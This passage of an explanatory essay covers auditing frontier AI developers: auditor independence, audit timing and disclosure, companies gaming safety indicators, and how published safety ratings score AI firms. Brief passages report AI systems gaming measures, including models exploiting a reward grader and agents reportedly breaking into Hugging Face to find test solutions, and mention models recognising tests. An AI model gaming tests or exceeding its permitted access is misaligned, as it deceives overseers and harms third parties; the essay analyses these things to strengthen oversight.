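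Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference was not simply due to one group having more honest auditors.

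Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants' emissions vary.) The reduction was modest, but it came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment.

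### Who should pay the auditor

Anthropic's work with the consulting company Accenture has some of the features that the Gujarat experiment removed. Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic (2025) also announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture, with plans for a dedicated business group and for training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to want Claude to do well, regardless of what it earns from the evaluation.

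Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, and its evaluators may report honestly. But under a Gujarat-style scheme, another body would choose the evaluator, pay it from a pool, and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests. The scheme would probably also exclude a company with a commercial partnership as large as Accenture's with Anthropic.

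Removing the fee is not enough to make an evaluator independent, because it still has a reason to be polite to a company that can decline to invite it back. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission is to its credit.

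An offer to buy an auditor can also create a conflict of interest. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. These periods can stop an evaluator from taking a job with the company right after assessing it, but an offer for the whole organisation is harder to deal with. An auditor should disclose any such offer, including one it refused.

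Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign auditors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues want alternative payment models explored urgently, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees auditors of listed companies. In the Developer N example, a simpler alternative is for the insurer to choose and pay the auditor, since it loses money if the audit is too lenient. However, Developer N could still look for a less demanding insurer.

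The comparison with Gujarat is weaker for AI in several respects. A technician can return to a chimney and take another reading, while two experts may honestly disagree about whether managers gave adequate reasons for a launch. The effect on back-checking is easy to calculate. If an auditor gains *G* by softening a finding, a second team repeats a share *q* of the work, and each repeat exposes a false finding with probability *d*, then the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if

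penalty > *G* ÷ (*q* × *d*)

Suppose softening a finding would keep a client worth $200,000, and the second team repeats 20 per cent of the work. If each repeat exposes 90 per cent of false findings, as it might for a count of gate decisions, the penalty must exceed about $1.1 million to deter softening. If it exposes only 30 per cent, as it might for a judgement of managers, the penalty must exceed about $3.3 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. Paying evaluators from a pool reduces *G* because the client can no longer take the fee away.

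Far fewer organisations can also audit a frontier AI developer than can measure a plant's air pollution. METR and Apollo have both worked with OpenAI, and randomly assigning one of three or four qualified auditors would change little. AI auditors may need to see a company's most valuable secrets, which pollution auditors don't, so AI developers have more reason to object to an auditor they didn't choose. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that polluted too much, which gave them a reason to respond to honest audits. No regulator has similar power over most AI risks, so better payment rules would probably improve auditors' honesty more than developers' safety.

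### When to audit and when conclusions expire

Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic assessments of slow-moving matters, reviews triggered by major changes, and automated monitoring of fast-changing systems. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The deadlines and tolerances below are illustrative.

| What the auditor examines at Developer N | Timing | The conclusion expires if |
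|---|---|---|
| Authority, board oversight, employment contracts, safety culture | Every year | The company rewrites its framework, replaces the head of safety or changes who can overrule a refusal |
| Tests, safeguards and approval of a major release | Before launch | Somebody changes the model, its tools or its filters in a way that could alter a test result |
| Response to a serious incident | Starts within five working days of discovery | New evidence changes the cause or severity |
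| Monitoring coverage, flags reviewed within 24 hours, planted actions caught | Continuous data, reviewed monthly | A figure falls below its tolerance, or the data stop for more than a day |

An annual review on its own would be too slow even for governance, given how often Anthropic revised its policy in 2026.

Conclusions about models go out of date faster. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about its models of 15 July came out 113 days after that date. Developer N releases a model about every two months, so a review that took as long would usually describe a model that the company had already replaced. It would still be useful evidence of how the company makes decisions, but an insurer shouldn't treat it as a finding about the current model.

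Developer N should agree in advance on what an auditor may see after an incident. If negotiations start only after a break-in, staff may have left by the time the auditor arrives. Besides requiring Developer N to keep its logs, the contract could let the auditor interview staff privately within a week of the break-in's discovery.

The company controls the continuous data feed, so Developer N could send the auditor accurate figures from the systems it monitors and none from those it doesn't. The auditor should periodically compare the list of monitored systems with the server logs, and occasionally plant a test action without telling the monitoring team. Expiry conditions give managers a reason to describe a change as minor, so the auditor should define in advance which changes trigger expiry.

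### What the report must disclose

A report should describe its method in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work, including how the auditor drew any samples and who chose the interviewees. It should also list any access the auditor asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reason, so that readers can judge whether the reason is plausible. For example, "We asked for internal messages about the six releases, and Developer N refused because they included personal data" is more informative than "We did not examine internal messages."

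Redactions need similar treatment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Its November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and secured them in its agreement with OpenAI. An auditor should refuse an engagement without them, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a report leaves out important evidence.

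The report should also record dissent. If three of Developer N's auditors consider its biological tests adequate and a fourth does not, the report should give the fourth auditor's reasons. It should include the company's response too, but keep it separate from the findings.

The report should give a level of assurance for each conclusion, because auditors rarely get equal access to every part of a company. The insurer might read: "We drew gate decisions from server logs ourselves, so our conclusion on release procedures meets AAL-2. We relied on the company's own account of its information security, so that conclusion meets only AAL-1. Both conclusions expire after 12 months, or sooner if Developer N changes its release rules or its security systems."

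The contract should also set a publication deadline. METR has proposed timely publication as a condition of its work, along with private staff interviews and openness about redactions and limits on access. A fixed date, such as 30 days after the company receives the draft, prevents managers from holding back an unfavourable report until after a launch or a sale of shares. METR's pilot in early 2026 offered companies a "silent exit option". Such an option may persuade a hesitant company to take part, but if companies can leave without the public knowing, the published audits will tend to be the favourable ones. If Developer N ends its audit early, the auditor should be free to publish the date, the work completed and the reason the company gave.

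## Finding and preventing the gaming of indicators

Even if the auditor is independent and has full access, Developer N can improve its indicators without improving safety. This is called gaming the indicators, and it becomes more tempting once an insurance discount depends on them.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018),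 he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording, about measures that become targets.

The social scientist Donald Campbell had already made a similar point in 1974, when he presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, some police forces that were judged by the share of crimes they solved failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

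Campbell's version adds the damage to the activity itself, which is important for an auditor. If Developer N's managers discourage staff from reporting incidents, the incident count becomes less accurate, and engineers also lose information they need to fix the problems.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone to have different goals from the person using the indicator.

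Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects every imperfect measure. If an indicator equals true safety plus a random error, the developer with the highest score will tend to have an error in its favor. Suppose an insurer ranks developers by an attack test, and true safety and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance. A developer that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points above average in true safety.

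Rare but enormous measurement errors are worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A developer with no logged incidents may have a broken log, so an auditor should check the best figures as carefully as the worst.

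Extremal failure occurs when an indicator moves outside the range in which it used to work. Among developers whose staff take between 2 and 24 hours to review a flagged event, those with faster reviews may well have better monitoring. But if the median review time is 20 seconds, staff are probably closing flags without reading them.

In causal failure, someone changes the indicator without affecting the goal. Careful developers may write long safety reports because they have run many tests, but a rule requiring longer reports would not produce more tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and the model then produces longer answers that are no better.

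Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the indicator. Developer N's managers might learn that the insurer counts only "serious" incidents and start calling serious incidents "moderate". An incentive can also create the problem it was meant to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, a bonus for each vulnerability fixed could reward engineers for creating more.

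An AI model may also try to game an indicator. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate the measure used to score them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a test.

### How rewarding one task can harm another

In the earlier model of the insurer's discount, effort on paperwork didn't make safety work any harder. But staff often divide a fixed number of hours between tasks. In that case, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* shows that rewarding the task an employer can measure may draw effort away from the one it can't.

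Suppose safety researchers at Developer N spend 100 hours a week running required tests, which are easy to count, and 100 hours looking for dangers that the tests miss. Managers then introduce a bonus for each completed test, and the researchers move 60 hours a week from searching to testing. The number of completed tests rises by 60 per cent. But if each task is of little use without the other, so that the value of the work is proportional to the product of the hours spent on each, that value falls by 36 per cent, from 100 × 100 to 160 × 40.

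This helps explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones can prevent significant distortion. An insurer could reduce the pressure to game indicators by giving a modest discount for meeting a standard, instead of a larger discount for every extra point. However, companies that fall just short of the standard would still have a reason to game their results.

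### Targets in English health care

Bevan and Hood studied what happened when the English National Health Service (NHS) put managers under strong pressure to meet such standards. From 2001 the government published star ratings for health care organisations, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal.

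Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40 per cent of these calls in time. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service achieved nearly 70 per cent.

Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In uncorrected records, the number of responses declined unevenly as the times grew longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergencies were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50.

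Hospital emergency departments had to see patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that they did so for 96 per cent of patients, but in a survey only 77 per cent reported being seen within that time. Doctors said hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the figures counted. Some hospitals also made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

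The figures for planned admissions are the best evidence that targets worked. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. However, spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at 3. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

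Bevan (2009) nevertheless argues in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets brought real improvements in care. LSE, where he worked, adds that waiting times fell in England and rose in Wales while funding and goals remained broadly similar in the two countries. Deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts also seems too rare to explain such a large difference, so much of the improvement was probably real.

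Nobody knows how much, because there was no systematic audit of the data. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suggest that the government had little reason to look for evidence that would cast doubt on its success. Goodhart makes a similar point about authorities that have set a target and want to show that they met it. A regulator that has publicly praised Developer N's falling incident count might also prefer not to examine that count.

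According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a review later changed the ambulance response limit for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and based it on when the right vehicle arrives.

An auditor can look for similar bunching at Developer N, where staff are supposed to review flagged events within 24 hours. Suppose the logs show 60 reviews in the last hour before the limit and 12 in the hour after it. Chance would almost never produce such a difference if a review were equally likely to fall in either hour. But people also hurry to meet deadlines, so the auditor should compare the reported times with the original system timestamps before accusing anyone.

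### The traces gaming leaves at an AI developer

The simplest trick is to relabel staff. If Developer N reclassifies 100 product employees as safety staff, safety staff rise from 8 to 13 per cent of its workforce. If these employees really changed jobs, their managers, projects and calendars should change too. If only their titles changed, all in the same week, the auditor should keep the figure at 8 per cent.

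Managers may narrow the definition of a serious incident. Suppose Developer N logged 8 serious and 20 moderate incidents two years ago, then 4 serious and 24 moderate ones last year. The total is still 28, which suggests that some incidents may have moved down a category. The auditor can reclassify both years' incidents under both definitions. If only 4 of the original 8 count as serious under the new definition, both years had the same number of serious incidents by that measure.

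It is harder to detect when a developer discourages staff from reporting incidents, because reports that were never filed leave no record. The auditor can look for disagreement between staff reports and other sources. If staff used to report one incident for every three that the automatic monitor found, and now report one for every twelve, they have probably become less willing to report. A better monitor could also explain the change, so the auditor should check whether the monitor now misses a smaller share of planted actions, and ask staff privately what happens to people who report problems.

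A company can also tune a model to a known test, for instance by training it to refuse the exact requests that the auditor used last year. The trace is a gap between old and new questions. Suppose the model gives harmful help on 5 of 500 familiar requests and 40 of 500 new ones. A difference of 7 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The new requests might just be harder, so the auditor should also give both sets to a model that has seen neither. (This is different from a model recognising that it is in a test, which can happen with new questions too.)

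Vague commitments can also protect a company by raising its measured compliance rate. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that ambiguity and a lack of concrete evidence give administrators more control over what people say about their programmes. Suppose Developer N has 40 commitments, of which 28 are specific enough to test, and it keeps 24 of those. It then rewrites its framework so that only 15 are testable, and keeps all 15. Its compliance rate rises from 86 to 100 per cent, although it keeps 9 fewer testable commitments than before.

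Finally, a company may time its work to the audit, as English hospitals did with their extra staff. If Developer N closes 120 corrective actions in a year, a steady pace would be about 5 every two weeks. If it closes 48 in the two weeks before the auditor arrives, the auditor should ask how long the actions had been open and whether the fixes worked. Continuous data would show whether the company keeps up this pace after the auditor leaves.

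### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can improve just because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and tests how easily common benchmarks allow this.

Ren and colleagues first collected models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models' results. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, between capability and each safety benchmark. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

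| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 0.777 |
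| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased assumptions | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Several safety benchmarks were therefore about as closely correlated with capability as the capability tests were with each other. On the sycophancy test, more capable models did worse.

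These correlations describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor would have to recalculate them for current ones. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because greater capability can prevent some accidents, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that one with a low correlation isn't necessarily good. But an auditor can use their method to estimate how much of an improvement came from capability alone. Suppose that, across earlier models, each extra point of capability went with 2 extra points on a safety test. If Developer N's new model gains 5 points of capability and 9 of safety, its safety gain is slightly below the 10 points the earlier pattern would predict, so the company shouldn't present it as evidence of better safety work.

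### Countermeasures and their costs

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. For Developer N, the auditor could ask a few engineers to spend a day planning how to improve the result on each indicator without making anything safer. The table lists defences against the tricks they are likely to find.

| Countermeasure | Example at Developer N | Cost or weakness |
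|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Keep one definition of a serious incident; if it has to change, use both versions for a year | An old definition may miss new kinds of harm |
| Paired indicators | Report the share of flags closed within 24 hours beside the share that a second reviewer reopens | Extra reviewing; the company may learn to game both |
| Undisclosed or rotating measures | Choose three of twelve possible process checks after the year ends | Harder to compare years; may seem unfair |
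| Random inspection | Arrive on a randomly chosen day and draw that week's gate files | Disrupts work and requires standing access |
| Checks of raw data | Recalculate review times from the original server logs | Slow, and exposes confidential information |
| Confidential staff interviews | Ask whether anyone has discouraged reports | Staff can be mistaken, and details may identify them |

A pair works best if gaming one indicator makes the other look worse. Staff who close flags without reading them will improve the first figure in the pair, but a second reviewer will reopen more of their cases. Pairing that figure with the median review time would add little, because careless closing improves both. Manheim's example is adding school tests in more subjects, which doesn't help if students cheat on all of them.

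Inspections can reveal things that nobody thought to measure. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every visit. An auditor who only receives data remotely would miss these tip-offs.

### How much inspection deters gaming

A company, like an auditor who softens findings, has no financial reason to cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose Developer N gains $100,000 by backdating an approval, and the penalty is $1 million. If inspections always detect backdating, the auditor must inspect more than 10 per cent of approvals to remove the incentive. If inspections detect only half of all backdating, the auditor must inspect more than 20 per cent. If inspections always detect it and the insurer takes back the gain as well as imposing the penalty,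 the threshold falls to just over 9 per cent.

Repeated gaming is easier to catch than a single instance. If Developer N backdates 12 of its 240 gate decisions and the auditor inspects 24 at random, the auditor has about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one backdated file. If only one file were backdated, the chance would be 10 per cent, which is another reason to inspect every release decision.

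Inspections alone cannot deter a company from gaming an indicator when the gain exceeds the maximum penalty. Suppose skipping a test lets Developer N launch a month earlier and earn an extra $50 million, while the contract limits the penalty to $20 million. Even if the auditor inspected every launch, the company would still gain $30 million by skipping the test. It would need a control that makes the test difficult to skip, such as launch software that requires an outside evaluator's electronic approval.

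Heavy penalties also do more harm to companies that make honest mistakes. If 2 per cent of an honest company's files contain clerical errors that look like backdating, a sample of 24 files has about a 38 per cent chance of including at least one such error. A suspicious file should therefore lead to an investigation, and the largest penalties should be reserved for cases with evidence that somebody meant to deceive.

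### Whether secret criteria are fair

Developer N could reasonably object to an auditor who keeps the criteria secret. The company can't plan to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and it can't tell whether the auditor chose the standard to reach a particular verdict. Manheim adds that rewards may seem arbitrary to people who don't understand the goal, and such rewards won't motivate them. Criteria also tend not to stay secret, because companies see who gets rewarded and infer what the auditor measured.

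But full disclosure makes gaming easy. Bevan and Hood suggest being open about the process but revealing some details only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are operating or exactly what speed will trigger them.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria but not the samples or tests. Developer N would know that its monitor must flag at least 90 per cent of planted unauthorised actions, but not what the actions are or when they will occur. It would also know that the auditor will inspect 24 gate files, but not which ones.

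The auditor can make this fairer by leaving a sealed copy of the tests with a third party before the audit starts, so that Developer N can later confirm that the auditor did not write harder tests after seeing its defences. The auditor could choose the files using numbers from a public lottery drawn after Developer N has locked its records. Developer N should then see the cases it failed and have a chance to contest them, after which the auditor would retire those tests. Writing new tests every year costs money. Their difficulty may also vary, so the auditor should repeat some unrevealed tests from the previous year for comparison.

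Companies that have been through several audits would still have an advantage, because they would know what kinds of tests to expect. The auditor can reduce this advantage by publishing retired tests that would not help an attacker.

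## What published ratings of AI developers measure

An insurer that can't wait for an audit of Developer N might look for a published rating instead. Several organisations rate AI developers from the outside, and each has already chosen and applied a set of indicators.

The broadest of these ratings is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which experts grade companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the companies' written safety frameworks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score how much companies disclose about their main models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) look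 for public evidence that companies kept eight promises the White House first obtained in 2023.

| Rating | Who is rated | Evidence | How companies earn points | Inputs, processes, outcomes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Public material up to 3 June 2026, plus a survey that 5 companies answered | Seven experts give letter grades in six domains | 10, 22, 5 | C+ to F (2.66 to 0.33 out of 4.3) |
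| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 companies | Safety frameworks only | Researchers score 65 weighted criteria from 0 to 100 per cent | 65, 0, 0 | 34 to 8 per cent; median 18 |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Companies' own transparency reports, or public information that the researchers found | Points for disclosures, up to 100 | All disclosure | 95 to 14; average 41 |
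| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | Companies' publications up to 31 December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no items | 2, 28, 0 | 83 to 13 per cent; average 53 |

In the counts of inputs, processes and outcomes, an item is an input if a company can satisfy it just by having, writing or signing something. Others might classify several items differently. For example, a standing reward for people who report flaws could be an input or a process. But under any reasonable classification, few items would be outcomes.

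Five of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators measure outcomes: four are sets of benchmark results, and the fifth is the company's record of major incidents and its response to them. All five are in one domain of nine indicators, and the index weights its six domains equally. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, outcomes would determine about 9 per cent of the overall grade. Many of the 22 process indicators have little to do with whether controls work. Eight concern what a company publishes, reports or says in public, including whether it answered the institute's own survey.

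### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The institute gave its seven reviewers a file of evidence on each company. Reviewers graded each company from A to F in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged those domain grades to get the company's overall score.

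Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and 2.28 in this one. That drop of 0.03 turned a C+ into a C in the results table, although the report's text still gives OpenAI a C+.

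It's harder to tell how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't calculate a kappa, or tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D. The institute admits a tension between letting experts set their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 in the December 2025 edition and 2.66 in the July 2026 edition. Between the last two editions, the company dropped its general pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The new framework may have been better in other ways, or the panel, which had gained a member, may have changed its standards. Readers can't tell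 which explanation is right without weights or individual grades.

### Silent companies and open models

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But companies with little to report may be less inclined to answer, so the pattern doesn't show that not answering lowered any company's grade.

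Not answering the survey probably lowered some companies' grades a little. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers can supply evidence that companies haven't published, such as details of a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai, which did. xAI failed to answer for the first time, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of others, including minors, so the missing survey can't explain the whole fall.

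Mistral said the index's framework isn't suited to how it develops models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, while the three top-ranked companies mostly sell access to models they run themselves.

The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once people have their own copies. A low mark there may be unfair to the company but informative about the risk, since an insurer would want to know that anyone can remove the safeguards. The objection also doesn't explain Mistral's F in governance and accountability, because the four indicators in that domain concern the company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it treats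 staff who raise concerns, none of which depends on whether its models are open. That F may reflect a lack of published evidence more than bad practice, since some reviewers found "not much to evaluate".

### Grading promises on paper

SaferAI's study avoids some of these problems by examining a single document from each company. It covers frameworks from twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. A framework scores 0 on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50 if it covers the subject moderately well and 100 if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". All 65 criteria measure an input, because a framework is a written policy even where it describes tests or safeguards.

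Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere, in last place, 8. SaferAI also calculated the score for a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That company would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75 per cent and the median was 20. More than half of the companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer or something close to it, and seven scored zero on internal audit. An auditor can use this result because a developer can't easily dismiss an arrangement as impractical when a competitor has already committed to it.

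SaferAI acknowledges that its scores have limitations. A company can earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, or for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an incompetent auditor. A company can also break its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually publish them. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework will score badly.

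SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 per cent score doesn't reflect the changes in version 3.0. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. One would expect G42 to rank well, since its adviser and its examiner have the same idea of a good framework.

One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The team discussed disagreements until few remained, and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. That lets a company contest a score, which the AI Safety Index makes difficult. But reviewers who have already seen a score are more likely to accept it, so this process doesn't measure how often independent graders would agree. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. For example, Meta scored 21 per cent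 and Google DeepMind 20. If the 65 criteria had equal weights, raising Google DeepMind's score on one criterion from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to its total, so three such changes would put it ahead of Meta.

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung had proposed grading frameworks from A to F on only seven criteria, including robustness. They did not grade any companies, and only four had published a framework at the time. SaferAI rightly objects that such broad criteria leave open which practices would satisfy them. However, a grader who asks whether a framework is robust can mark down a threshold that is too high, while a grader using SaferAI's checklist has to give credit for having a threshold, even if it is too high. The rubric's criteria are therefore more relevant than SaferAI's but harder to verify. An auditor with access to the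 company could use the checklist to find missing provisions and the broader criteria to judge the provisions that are present.

### Grading disclosure

The Transparency Index awards companies points for telling the public about their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. It covers subjects ranging from the data and computing power that went into a model to the model's risks and its effects on society. In the 2024 edition, for instance, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, and the researchers treated this as useful new information whether or not it was good practice.

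Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to submit transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for the six scored companies that didn't. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score depends partly on how much work a company puts into reporting.

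The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about this comparison, because the researchers had added new indicators and companies. Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The White House study comes closer to measuring whether companies did what they promised. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 items taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company received one point for each item its own publications showed it had fulfilled, and none otherwise. When the scorers disagreed on an item, they wrote more specific criteria. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest,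 with 13 per cent.

The scores are hardest to interpret where companies have good reason to keep information secret. Companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had poor security, others may have withheld details that could help thieves, and several do very little model development. Wang and colleagues also note that companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments. An auditor working inside a company could check its security without publishing the details, so a private audit could add a lot to a public rating here.

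### How far the rankings agree

Only four companies appear in all four ratings. The table adds xAI, which appears in three.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Wan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group | At least 60% |
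| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group | At least 60% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Bottom group | Not rated |

The first two ratings put the five companies in almost the same order, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapping places. Two random orderings of five companies would agree this closely only about 4 per cent of the time. SaferAI attributes the difference to the narrow focus of its rating. Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. Google DeepMind does better in ratings that also count research and published test results.

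The four ratings agree much more closely than the corporate governance ratings that Daines and colleagues studied, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In its domain on safety frameworks, the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two ratings are not independent. All four also depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that writes a great deal about safety will probably score higher on every rating than one that writes almost nothing, whatever their internal practices.

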